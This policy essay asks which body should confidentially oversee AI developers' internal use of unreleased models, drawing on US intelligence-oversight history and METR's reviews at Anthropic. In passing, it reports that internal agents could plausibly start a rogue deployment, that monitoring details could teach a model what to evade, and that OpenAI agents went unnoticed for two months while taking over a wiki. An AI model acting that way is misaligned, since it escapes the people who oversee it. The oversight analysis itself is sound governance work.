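# Who Should Oversee Secret AI Development: Legislators, Executive Officials, Judges or Expert Boards

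## What is kept secret, and who might be let in

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) use their strongest models internally before anyone else can. Staff at firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use unreleased models to write code, run experiments and help train the next model, usually for weeks or months, and some of these models are never released. The public cannot see this work and so cannot judge it, but publishing all of it would reveal details that would help a rival or a thief. Democracies faced a similar problem with their intelligence agencies, and they responded by showing the secrets to a few outsiders who were sworn to silence. The same arrangement for AI would need confidential overseers, meaning people or bodies outside the developer that may see its secret work and must keep it secret. The open question is whether these overseers should be legislators,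 executive officials, judges or boards of experts.

### Work behind the company's doors

Internal deployment means a developer's use of its own AI model inside the company, before or without public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) was an early study of how to govern it, published by Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior. The paper predicted that a growing number of the most capable systems would be used only inside the companies that built them, possibly for as long as they were in service. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labor these companies employ, the paper argued, so a company that automates their work would pull ahead of the others and might then prefer to keep its best model to itself.

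Anthropic used its model Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models far stronger than anything they sell, and that people inside both companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Her account rests on more than two dozen unnamed sources, and nobody outside the companies can check how much stronger the unreleased models are.

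A model used inside the company also differs from the same model on sale. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists the differences. Companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request because nobody has trained them to refuse. An internal model may have permission to change experimental code, launch training runs or use other AI systems, and an employee with the right access can rewrite its standing instructions. Engineers can also retrain it on company data week after week, so a safety assessment from January may no longer describe the model in use in March.

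*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines internal deployment by the task, so a model counts if it does work that shapes the developer's research or infrastructure, even if customers can also buy it. An overseer with authority only over unreleased models would lose that authority the day a model went on sale, even though the model might still be rewriting the company's training code.

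Outsiders do not know what unreleased models can do or how they scored on safety tests. They also cannot tell how much AI research the models now carry out, or how much of it a person checks. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Outsiders learn of incidents late, if at all. They can learn about a product on the market without its maker's cooperation, because users complain, academics test it and journalists write about it, but they have no such sources for models used only inside a company. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator must know what a company is running to establish that the law covers it, but has no power to demand that information until it has established this. They contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring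 data.

California and New York have gone furthest among the American states in addressing internal use in law. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. The office does not receive the test data behind these summaries and, as Kwon and Casper point out, has no independent means of checking them. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovery, but the definition is narrow. The category for theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, covers only thefts that result in death or bodily injury.

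### Three grounds for secrecy, and whom each admits

Developers and governments have three respectable reasons to keep AI development secret from the public: trade secrets, security against theft, and government classification. People often treat these as one reason, but each excludes different people.

A trade secret is business information that has value because competitors lack it. Training methods qualify, and the way a company divides its computing power may too. Charnock and colleagues note that such figures could alert rivals to a new training run well before release, or push them to speed up their own. A non-disclosure agreement is enough to protect this kind of secret, so the developer can admit anyone who signs one and does not work for a competitor.

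The fullest example of outside access so far is that given to the nonprofit evaluator METR. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and private information on how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. Outsiders would not have had this serious finding without that access. However, the companies could accept or refuse the terms. Any of them could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, and each could redact what it had shared. METR also acknowledged that its need for good working relationships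 affected its judgment calls, including decisions to leave out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment. A second exercise, for August to October 2026, appears in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

Paid auditors get access in the same way. Six companies that signed an AI accord with the White House agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Martinez (2025) observes that developers often hold other firms' proprietary information under non-disclosure agreements, and that SB 53 permits redactions only in documents the developer publishes. A developer could therefore have to disclose information to the state that it has agreed to keep secret for a supplier.

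Theft is a separate concern, and promises of confidentiality do little to prevent it. Even an entirely honest overseer can have secrets stolen from a poorly secured laptop. An attacker can learn what to evade from a description of how a company monitors its models, and a misbehaving model might too. The risk of theft is a reason to admit only a few people, whose own computers and staff can withstand a capable intruder, and to inspect material on the developer's premises rather than send copies elsewhere. Charnock and colleagues think encrypted transfers and secure document systems, which auditors in other industries already use, would be enough in most cases. SB 53 similarly requires the state office to limit reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know.

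Outsiders find security flaws, so shutting them all out on security grounds would leave some flaws undiscovered. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, and British and American government testers who found ways around safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI had shown them before release. A good record does not guarantee access, however. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that in September the White House asked the same two companies to hold models back from British testers until it had taken steps to make sure US systems were secure.

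Government classification is a legal status that a developer can neither impose nor waive. Under the executive order that has governed it since 2009, it covers only information that the US government owns, controls or has had produced for it. A company's own research does not become classified just because it is dangerous. Nuclear weapons design is an exception. The government treats it as secret whoever produced it, so a test of whether a model could help build a nuclear bomb may be classified from the start. Once the government runs its own tests or commissions a model for military use, it can classify the results. The executive branch then decides which outsiders get access, and an evaluator with a signed agreement and the company's permission still cannot see the results without its approval.

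Officials can keep information secret without classifying it. In the summer of 2026, the White House began working out a safety process with AI companies, and many of its details were confidential (Tucker, 2026, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*). The administration later declined to produce key documents on its voluntary testing framework after a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

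Embarrassment is also a motive for secrecy, though nobody cites it as a justification. Charnock and colleagues say that developers may hesitate to disclose evidence of weak safety practices. SB 53 allows developers to redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but not to avoid embarrassment. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit. These rules hardly matter for internal use, because the public gets no document. A California State Assembly analysis lists the removal of internal-use risk assessments from public disclosure among the changes to the bill.

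### How the United States came to oversee its spies

Congress once left oversight of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to a few informal subcommittees. That ended after 1975, when a Senate committee led by Frank Church of Idaho investigated the intelligence agencies and exposed plots to assassinate foreign leaders, the opening of Americans' mail and the FBI's harassment of civil rights leaders. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee on May 19, 1976, by 72 votes to 22.

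*How We Got SSCI with a Little Help from CIA*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, recounts how senators sought the CIA's comments in confidence while drafting the rules for the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. An early draft required the CIA director to keep the committee informed of "all" intelligence activities. Agency officials replied that no director could know of them all, and that the wording "would commit us to a lie". The Senate removed the word "all". It also set up the committee by resolution instead of by statute, which let senators assert a right to disclose secrets over the president's objection without an immediate constitutional fight. The final text required the full Senate to agree to any such disclosure. The piece treats the consultation as the start of a healthy working relationship, but it also let the agency help narrow its own duty to report. Anyone designing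 an overseer for AI will face the same bargaining, since the developers know best what there is to report.

The House of Representatives created its own intelligence committee in 1977. In 1978, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) required the government to get an order from a special court, sitting in secret, before wiretapping people inside the United States for foreign intelligence. After the attacks of September 11, 2001 led to a large expansion of surveillance, Congress set up the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) inside the White House in 2004, and in 2007 rebuilt it as an independent agency with five members who review counterterrorism programs.

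These bodies, together with the ordinary executive agency, supply the four seats in which Congress could place the power to oversee AI developers:

- A congressional committee would take secret briefings from developers and question their executives.
- An executive agency would send officials who answer to the president to test models and inspect the companies.
- A court modeled on the FISA court would have federal judges rule in closed session on whether a developer may go ahead with particular work.
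- A board modeled on the PCLOB would have a handful of appointed experts from both parties review the secret work and report on it.

### Who needs a clearance

A security clearance is the executive branch's permission for a person to see classified information. It normally follows a background investigation, and the holder must also sign a secrecy agreement and show a need to know the particular secret. Members of Congress and federal judges hold no clearances but see secrets because of the office they hold, on the theory that one branch of government should not vet the elected or appointed members of another.

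Only they have that privilege. Congressional staff need clearances, and so do court staff who handle classified papers. Members of the PCLOB need them too, even though the president nominates them and the Senate confirms them. The executive can therefore delay an expert board by processing its members' clearances slowly. It cannot delay a senator this way, but it can delay the engineer a senator wants to bring along, who may matter more on AI. Holding office does not give access to everything, either. For the most sensitive covert operations, the law lets the president inform only the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders of both chambers and the heads of both parties on the two intelligence committees.

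All of this applies only to classified information. An overseer who examines a private developer's unclassified work needs no clearance unless Congress requires one. But a body that looked into hacking or weapons capabilities would soon encounter classified material, so its members would probably need clearances for part of their work.

### A spy agency and a private company

The analogy with intelligence has one large weakness. AI overseers would monitor private firms, and perhaps a government in partnership with them, whereas intelligence overseers monitor a government.

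Congress funds intelligence agencies and the president can dismiss their directors, but an AI company raises its own money and chooses its own chief executive. It also has rights against the state that no agency has, including protection from unreasonable searches, and the Supreme Court has held that a trade secret can be property that the government must pay for if it takes it. An overseer of AI therefore needs a statute, a subpoena or the company's consent before it sees anything. METR relied on consent. The overseer would also hold the secrets of several competing companies at once, and any of them might later offer the overseer's staff jobs.

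The questions also differ. The overseers of the 1970s mainly had to judge whether an agency had broken the law or abused citizens, which a lawyer or an experienced politician can do. Overseers of AI need engineers to judge whether a model would deceive the people who monitor it.

The biggest difference from intelligence oversight is the position of the executive branch. In intelligence, the executive is the one being overseen, which is why the reforms of 1976 to 1978 gave oversight roles to Congress and the courts. The executive starts out as an outsider to a private AI company, so an executive agency is a reasonable candidate to oversee it, but only while the government stays independent of the company. Stix and colleagues suggest that developers might trade transparency for energy and better security from the government, and they allow that companies may one day merge with government projects.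 The more the state depends on a developer's secret models, the more an executive overseer would be checking its own partner, and the stronger the reasons for turning to Congress or the courts.

### What an overseer might do

"Oversight" covers at least five tasks, and a body that is good at one may be hopeless at another.

| Task | What the overseer does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| To see | Reads internal documents, uses the unreleased model, questions staff | A right of access, and a safe place to keep what it learns |
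| To judge | Works out whether the developer's safety claims are true | Engineers, computing power and time |
| To approve | Permits or refuses work before it starts | A standard to apply, and quick decisions |
| To stop | Orders a halt to work already under way | Legal force, and early news of trouble |
| To inform the public | Publishes findings without giving away the secrets | A right to publish when the developer or the government objects |

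Approval is the most demanding of these for an AI overseer. The FISA court works by prior approval, meaning that work cannot go ahead until it passes review. This suits wiretaps because somebody has to ask for them. Internal deployment often has no point at which anyone would ask, and Kwon and Casper observe that a model can drift from experiment into daily use without anyone deciding to deploy it. After-the-fact review, of work that is under way or finished, avoids this problem but comes too late to prevent harm that cannot be undone.

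Access to information also doesn't guarantee that an overseer can check it or act on it. California's emergency office sees summaries but has no independent way to test them. METR could test the models themselves, but it had no power to stop anything it found.

Informing the public is the task that overseers most easily lose. The small Commerce Department center that tests AI models has stopped publishing its research, according to N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, and in August Congress began asking why. From January 2027, California's office must produce an annual report on safety incidents, but the information will be anonymized and aggregated, so voters who read it will not learn which company had an incident.

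## The four tests of an overseer

An overseer should be accountable, competent, independent and fast. These four tests help to choose between a committee, an agency, a court and a board only if each is specific enough that a candidate could fail it. Much of the evidence on what the tests mean in practice comes from a review that METR carried out inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access that few outsiders have had at any developer.

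### Accountability and what voters can learn

Democratic accountability means that voters, or the people they elect, can learn how an overseer acted and replace it. In the executive branch, voters elect a president, the president appoints the head of an agency, and the agency sends inspectors to a developer. Each level can dismiss the one below it, and news of what the inspectors did has to pass back up through the same levels. A senator on a committee is closer to the voters, although only one state's voters can remove each senator. A judge is furthest away, because a president and Senate who regret an appointment can do almost nothing about it.

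Secrecy does not remove the power to dismiss officials, but it keeps the public from learning about their failures. A president who privately learns that an inspector missed something can still fire the person responsible. Voters who never hear of it cannot credit the president for acting or blame him for doing nothing, so the last elected official who knows the secret answers to nobody for it.

The same thing can happen even when outsiders are given access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid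 Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown others how to go faster.

METR did keep the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Any confidential overseer should have at least this much freedom, because voters who know that evidence is missing can ask an elected official to examine it.

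Without an outside reader, voters may not know there is anything to ask about. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure plausible. Brinsa is a consultant commenting on METR's work, so his account is secondhand, but voters could not have found the difference he describes on their own.

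Applying the test means asking whether voters learn what the overseer decided, whether any official they elect can see its reasons, and how soon that official could replace the overseer.

### Three kinds of competence

An overseer of AI needs technical understanding, legal judgment and the ability to weigh public values, and few people have all three.

Technical understanding largely means knowing how much a piece of evidence proves. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees said in informal polls that the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive on average. A legislator reading that figure alone might have called an emergency hearing. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated it as very weak evidence because staff had answered with little effort and faster individuals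 do not make a whole company faster by the same amount. METR's own estimate was a factor of 2, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3. Even so, its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence, and METR's view of what might slow progress over the next year changed several times during the review.

AI cannot yet replace the engineers an overseer lacks, at least for designing new tests of AI systems. METR asked models to design such tests, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

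Legal judgment means applying a rule to facts, for example deciding whether a theft of model weights meets California's narrow definition of a critical incident, or whether a redaction protects a real trade secret. Lawyers are good at this once the facts have been correctly explained to them.

Weighing public values is a different kind of test. McCandlish defends the redactions as a trade-off between the public's ability to check METR and the danger of helping other developers accelerate. An engineer can estimate how much a given detail would help a rival, but how much public ignorance to accept to prevent that is a political question. Engineers have no better claim to answer it than anyone else. Elected officials have the best claim, if they understand the engineer's estimate.

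An overseer's members do not need every skill themselves, because they can hire engineers and lawyers. But members who cannot follow the advice they receive can only choose which adviser to trust. The test of competence should therefore cover the members as well as their staff.

### Independence from whom

An overseer of AI needs to be independent of at least four actors: the developer, the president, a political party and the security services. In practice, its independence from each depends on whether that actor can choose, pay or dismiss the overseer, withhold information from it, or keep it quiet.

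METR was only partly independent of Anthropic, the developer. McCandlish wrote that METR had complete independence to form its conclusions, and METR confirmed that it could freely share its highest-level ones. But Anthropic had invited METR in and controlled what it saw and what it could publish.

Independence from the president matters most when the president already has a position. Donald Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, as ETV Bharat notes. An official whom Trump can dismiss would contradict his boss by finding that a developer should stop. No president can dismiss a member of Congress, but members depend on their parties for committee seats and help with campaigns. The usual remedy is to appoint people from both parties, which works only while the parties disagree. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, writes in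 *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) that both parties agree AI is key to winning a new cold war with China, so Congress may have little interest in oversight.

The security services also want strong models for their own work, which is easy to forget because they look like neutral experts. They hold much of the information about foreign threats. An overseer that relies only on them to judge the danger of a delay cannot tell whether they are exaggerating it.

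### The parts of response time

Speed means a short response time, which runs from an event inside a developer to the moment an overseer's decision takes effect. It has five parts:

- Notice lasts until the overseer learns that something has happened.
- Access lasts until it can see the relevant material or use the model.
- Understanding lasts until its staff know what the material shows.
- Decision lasts until the people with authority choose what to do.
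- Effect lasts until the developer has actually done it.

The delays in each part add up, and they have different causes. The power to halt work within an hour does little good if the developer takes the 15 days that California allows for reporting most incidents. Hiring more engineers shortens the third part, but it doesn't shorten the second if the developer's lawyers are contesting access.

METR's work at Anthropic shows how long an outside review can take. Anthropic's August risk report covered the models it had on July 15. METR started at the company on August 12 and finished on October 29, according to Infobae, and published its review on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the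 company's early-warning threshold. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes Anthropic's threshold as the point at which AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Outsiders learned of the possible crossing 113 days after July 15. By then, Anthropic had finished training two more models, one in August or September and another in September or October, according to The Indian Express.

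Those 113 days include no time for decision or effect, because METR had no power to order anything. They also understate how long access took, since McCandlish says the process began earlier in the year. But METR was investigating the pace of the whole company, and a narrower question would take less time. METR's standard measurement of a single model takes at least one to two weeks, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In theory, the test runs need only about a day. Broken equipment, faulty tasks and checks for cheating take up much of the rest.

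### How far AI moves during a review

Whether 30 days is fast depends on how much the models change in that time. METR's best-known measure of change is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. It measures the difficulty of the tasks and does not show how long a model can work unattended.

METR (2026) reported in January that the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. On November 20, Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, gave a more recent figure of about four months. At that rate, a 30-day review lasts about a quarter of a doubling period, so the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(1/4), or about 1.2, during the review. In a year it doubles three times, growing by a factor of eight.

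| Length of review | Growth if doubling takes four months | Growth if doubling takes seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 1.09-fold | 1.05-fold |
| 30 days | 1.19-fold | 1.10-fold |
| 11 weeks, as at Anthropic | 1.55-fold | 1.28-fold |
| One year | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |

METR put Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. At the faster rate, the best model would reach about 14 hours after a 30-day review and 96 hours, or twelve eight-hour working days, after a year-long inquiry. But Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. A month's growth is small compared with that range, though a year's growth would take the estimate above the top of it.

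The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error of 10 percent in a four-month doubling time would put a year's growth anywhere between about 6.6-fold and tenfold. The measurements are weakest for the longest tasks. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it warns that measurements above 16 hours on that set are unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, have since updated METR's measurements, adding far longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

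A time horizon eight times as long does not mean eight times the ability, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. The tasks used to measure the horizon are also tidier than real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's data that the length of real tasks its models could finish 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implied. His objection is especially relevant here because AI deployed internally does real work. However, he used little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

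The eightfold figure mainly suggests that an overseer's evidence can quickly go out of date. A 30-day review would probably end while the model it examined was still the best in use. A year-long inquiry into one model would end after the company had replaced it, perhaps several times. Long inquiries are better suited to questions that still matter after a model is replaced, such as whether managers ignored their own safety staff.

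### Deeks and the double black box

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, explains how AI weakens oversight of secret government decisions. The first black box is national security secrecy, which hides those decisions from the public. The second is AI itself, whose users and even programmers often cannot tell why a system produced a particular answer. When an intelligence agency relies on AI, the public cannot see the decision, and the officials who made it may be unable to explain it.

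Deeks argues that because the public cannot see inside the first box, it relies on stand-ins she calls "secrecy surrogates". The main ones are Congress, the courts and the executive branch's own lawyers, with help from inspectors general and whistleblowers. They are supposed to make sure that the government obeys the law, acts competently, takes responsibility for errors and gives reasons for its actions. Opaque AI makes this harder for each of them.

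- Congress already struggles to get access to secret programs and to understand complicated technology once it does. With AI, its members may not even know which incidents deserve an investigation, because they can't tell whether a machine's recommendation lay behind a failure.
- Courts rarely hear national security cases, and when they do, judges tend to defer to the executive. Their unfamiliarity with the technology gives them another reason to defer.
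- Executive lawyers can question a human official about his reasons, but they cannot easily find out what an algorithm weighed or whether somebody collected its training data unlawfully. Influence passes to engineers, who build values into a system when they choose what it should optimize.

*Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's excerpt from the book, describes a case that predates current AI systems. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence misunderstood how the National Security Agency's surveillance tools worked and then misdescribed them to the FISA court. The judges were independent and competent in law, but they relied on an account from people who misunderstood the technology. Deeks expects such errors to become common with AI.

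Deeks's book is about the government's use of AI, and it treats private developers mostly as suppliers or as possible checks on the state. *The Double Black Box*, her summary in Just Security, says technology companies have some power to restrain the government because it needs their expertise and cooperation. Oversight of developers has to treat these companies as subjects of scrutiny instead of as checks. Deeks herself gives reasons to scrutinize them, warning that they may misstate how reliable their systems are or refuse to share their data.

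The opacity of AI is almost the same problem at a developer as in government, because a model is no easier to interpret in a company's office than in an intelligence agency. An overseer at the developer would have one advantage over the government lawyers Deeks describes, who struggle to trace what a contractor did before the government bought its product. The training records and the engineers would be in the same building as the overseer. The overseer would still need a right of access to them, which government lawyers more often have.

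The stand-ins suit companies less well. A company's lawyers work for the company, so they cannot replace executive lawyers, whom the public expects to hold their own government to the law. Courts might oversee companies better than they oversee spies, because judges have less reason to defer to a private firm, at least until the government tells them that national security is at stake. But someone has to bring a case, and people outside the company rarely know enough about its internal use of AI to do so. The freedom of information law, which gives the public some view of agencies, does not cover contractors or developers that work only for themselves.

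Deeks wants Congress to adapt its existing reporting rules to AI, including those on covert action and the requirement that presidents report military action within 48 hours. Patel objects that these rules depend on separate, identifiable actions, whereas an AI system may run in the background all day. The objection is at least as strong for internal deployment, which often begins without any decision that could be reported. A duty to notify would need some other trigger, such as a new permission for the model or a test score above a set level.

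### Where the tests conflict

A long term or protection from removal lets an overseer give bad news to the president who appointed it, but it also keeps a lazy or mistaken overseer in place. Secrecy makes this tradeoff worse than it is elsewhere in government, because voters who cannot see the work cannot tell whether the overseer is brave or bad at the job. With short terms, an overseer who wants another appointment has to please whoever grants it.

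Competence conflicts with independence from the developer, since most people who know how to train the strongest models learned it at the few companies that do so. Barring recent employees of those companies would exclude some people with loyalties to the developer, but also many of the best candidates. Patel describes a related problem inside government, where the chief AI officers of the national security agencies have to promote AI and also make sure that it is safe and respects people's rights. Separating the two jobs would remove the conflict of interest, but she warns that it might also cut the overseers off from the work and leave them with little influence.

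Speed and security against leaks both favor having few overseers. One official can order a halt in an afternoon, while a committee or board has to meet, argue and vote. Deeks argues against small groups by citing the Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964, when the White House falsely claimed that North Vietnam had attacked two American destroyers. She argues that Congress would probably not have given President Johnson such broad authority to fight if more officials and members of Congress had known the truth. She fears that AI will make the group even smaller, because few senior officials can judge the systems, and that those few will fall into groupthink.

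Access can also conflict with accountability. METR saw unreleased test scores and training data under terms that let Anthropic redact the results, and a company that expected full publication might have shown it much less. An overseer with subpoena power would not have to accept such terms from the developer, but it might still have to negotiate with the executive branch over any classified findings.

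## Congressional committees

Members of Congress are the only potential overseers of secret AI work who answer directly to voters, and they have about half a century of practice overseeing the intelligence agencies. The two intelligence committees have real powers, though presidents and agencies have repeatedly found ways around them. Democrats, who take control of both chambers in January 2027, are arguing over whether AI needs its own committee.

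### How the intelligence committees work

The Senate Intelligence Committee has 17 members, and the majority party gets only one more seat than the minority, however large its majority in the Senate. The House Intelligence Committee is easier for one party to control because the Speaker appoints its members. In January 2025, Speaker Mike Johnson replaced its Republican chairman, Mike Turner, with Rick Crawford of Arkansas. Turner told CBS News that Johnson had cited "concerns from Mar-a-Lago", Donald Trump's home. Johnson said the decision was the House's own. A Speaker who wants to please the president can therefore take away a member's access to secrets.

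A few dozen staff with security clearances do most of the reading. The committees also write a yearly bill that authorizes intelligence spending, with the figures in a classified annex. Their power over money is limited because separate appropriations committees decide how much the agencies get. An agency that dislikes its instructions can take its case to the appropriators, who also have to fund the rest of the government.

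Both committees can issue subpoenas, legal orders to testify or hand over documents. Subpoenas work poorly against intelligence agencies because the Justice Department, which also answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute an official who defies one. Private companies are easier to compel because a 1978 law lets the Senate ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena against them. The Senate used this law against Carl Ferrer, chief executive of the advertising site Backpage. A subcommittee subpoenaed him on October 1, 2015, and a judge ordered him to comply about ten months later, on August 5, 2016. If AI time horizons double every four months, they grow more than fivefold in ten months.

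A committee can only subpoena what it knows to ask for, so its right to be informed without asking matters more than its power to subpoena. Since 1980, the law has required the heads of intelligence agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, including planned operations and significant failures. Congress took the phrase from the 1946 law that created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Agencies may withhold some details to protect sources and methods. No federal law places a similar duty on AI developers.

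Covert action, secret operations that the United States does not intend to acknowledge, has its own rules. The president must approve each operation in a written finding and report it to the committees, normally before it starts. In "extraordinary circumstances" the president may tell only the Gang of Eight. Since 2010, a president who does this has had to give written reasons, describe the finding to the other committee members in general terms, and reconsider the restriction every 180 days. The eight cannot veto the operation, but they can protest in private or try to cut its funding. Cutting the funding would require the votes of colleagues who do not know what the money is for.

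### Three reasons to choose legislators

Members of Congress are elected, control public money and can change the law. These are the usual reasons for giving them oversight, but secrecy weakens each one.

Elections give senators little reason to oversee secret AI development well, because voters cannot see that work. A senator who spends a month finding out that a developer's monitoring does not work cannot campaign on the finding, and one who skips the briefings loses no votes for it. Voters can still replace either senator, but for reasons unrelated to their oversight of AI.

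Congress funds federal agencies, which gives it leverage over them that it lacks over developers. It could still make federal contracts conditional on access, and it decides whether any other overseer can afford engineers. But most members give secret budgets little scrutiny. *The Boston Globe* reported in 2006 that few House members read the classified parts of the intelligence bills before voting on them.

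The power to change the law is the strongest of the three, since no agency, court or board can give itself new authority. But a legislator needs a majority to use it, and it is hard to persuade colleagues with facts they are not allowed to hear. In 2011, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon knew from the intelligence committee that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using the Patriot Act to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. He could tell the Senate only that people would be "stunned" and "angry" when they learned how the government read the law. The Senate renewed the law by 72 votes to 23. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the program to the press.

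AI legislation has stalled even when no secret was involved. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner of Virginia asked the Senate on September 29 to pass a bill by unanimous consent. The bill would have created an AI safety board in the Commerce Department, with access to new models at least 45 days before release. A single objection blocks such a request, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected. The 45-day deadline also would not have helped with a model that its developer never meant to release.

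After the midterm elections, Democrats will have majorities in both chambers of Congress but too few seats to guarantee that a bill becomes law. They will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Ending a filibuster, the delaying tactic that can stop most Senate bills, takes 60 votes. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Trump has repeatedly said that AI needs little regulation, the Associated Press notes in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, so Democrats would need Republican help to pass almost anything binding.

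### Police patrols and fire alarms

The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz explained in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) why Congress seems to neglect oversight. They distinguished two kinds. In "police patrol" oversight, members examine a sample of an agency's activities on their own initiative, looking for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups the means to spot violations and complain about them, and they act when someone complains.

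McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members of Congress sensibly prefer alarms to patrols. Patrols use up members' time on conduct that bothers none of their supporters. When an alarm is raised, members know that somebody cares about the problem, the person who raised the alarm has done much of the work of finding it, and members get the credit for fixing it. Apparent neglect may therefore be an efficient way to control agencies.

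Congress can rely on outside complaints to alert it to problems only if people outside government can see those problems. Farmers notice when the Agriculture Department changes a subsidy, but people do not notice when the NSA collects their phone records. Members who wait for complaints will therefore neglect secret programs until someone leaks. Congress created the intelligence committees partly to do the routine monitoring that its members otherwise avoid.

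Customers and researchers can raise the alarm about an AI product on sale, but only employees and a few invited evaluators can do so about AI deployed internally. Internal work sometimes has effects outside the company that others can detect. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* recounts how OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki for two months. No monitoring system caught them, and two outside researchers found them by searching the internet. Outsiders could not have found the same behavior on OpenAI's own servers.

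If the law protected employees who warn Congress, committees would hear about some problems they now miss. They would still not hear about failures that employees had missed or had come to regard as normal. To find those, a committee overseeing internal deployment would have to read routine records even when nobody has complained.

### Expertise and votes

Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford University, has done the best-known work on why members of Congress do little routine monitoring of the intelligence agencies. In *Congressional Intelligence Oversight* (2010), she and Julie Quinn found that the intelligence committees were less active than the other committees they studied, and that the interest groups that push members to do oversight in other fields were scarce. Members of the intelligence committees also have little to announce, whereas a member of an armed services committee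 can announce a shipyard contract won for the district.

Zegart's *Eyes on Spies* (2011) adds that members seldom arrive with intelligence experience and often leave before they have gained much. House rules generally limit a member to four two-year terms on the committee in any six, to stop members from growing too close to the agencies. The Senate dropped its eight-year limit in 2004 because it decided that experience mattered more. Overseeing AI would involve the same choice, since a member might need several years to learn the subject, and developers would have that time to win the member over.

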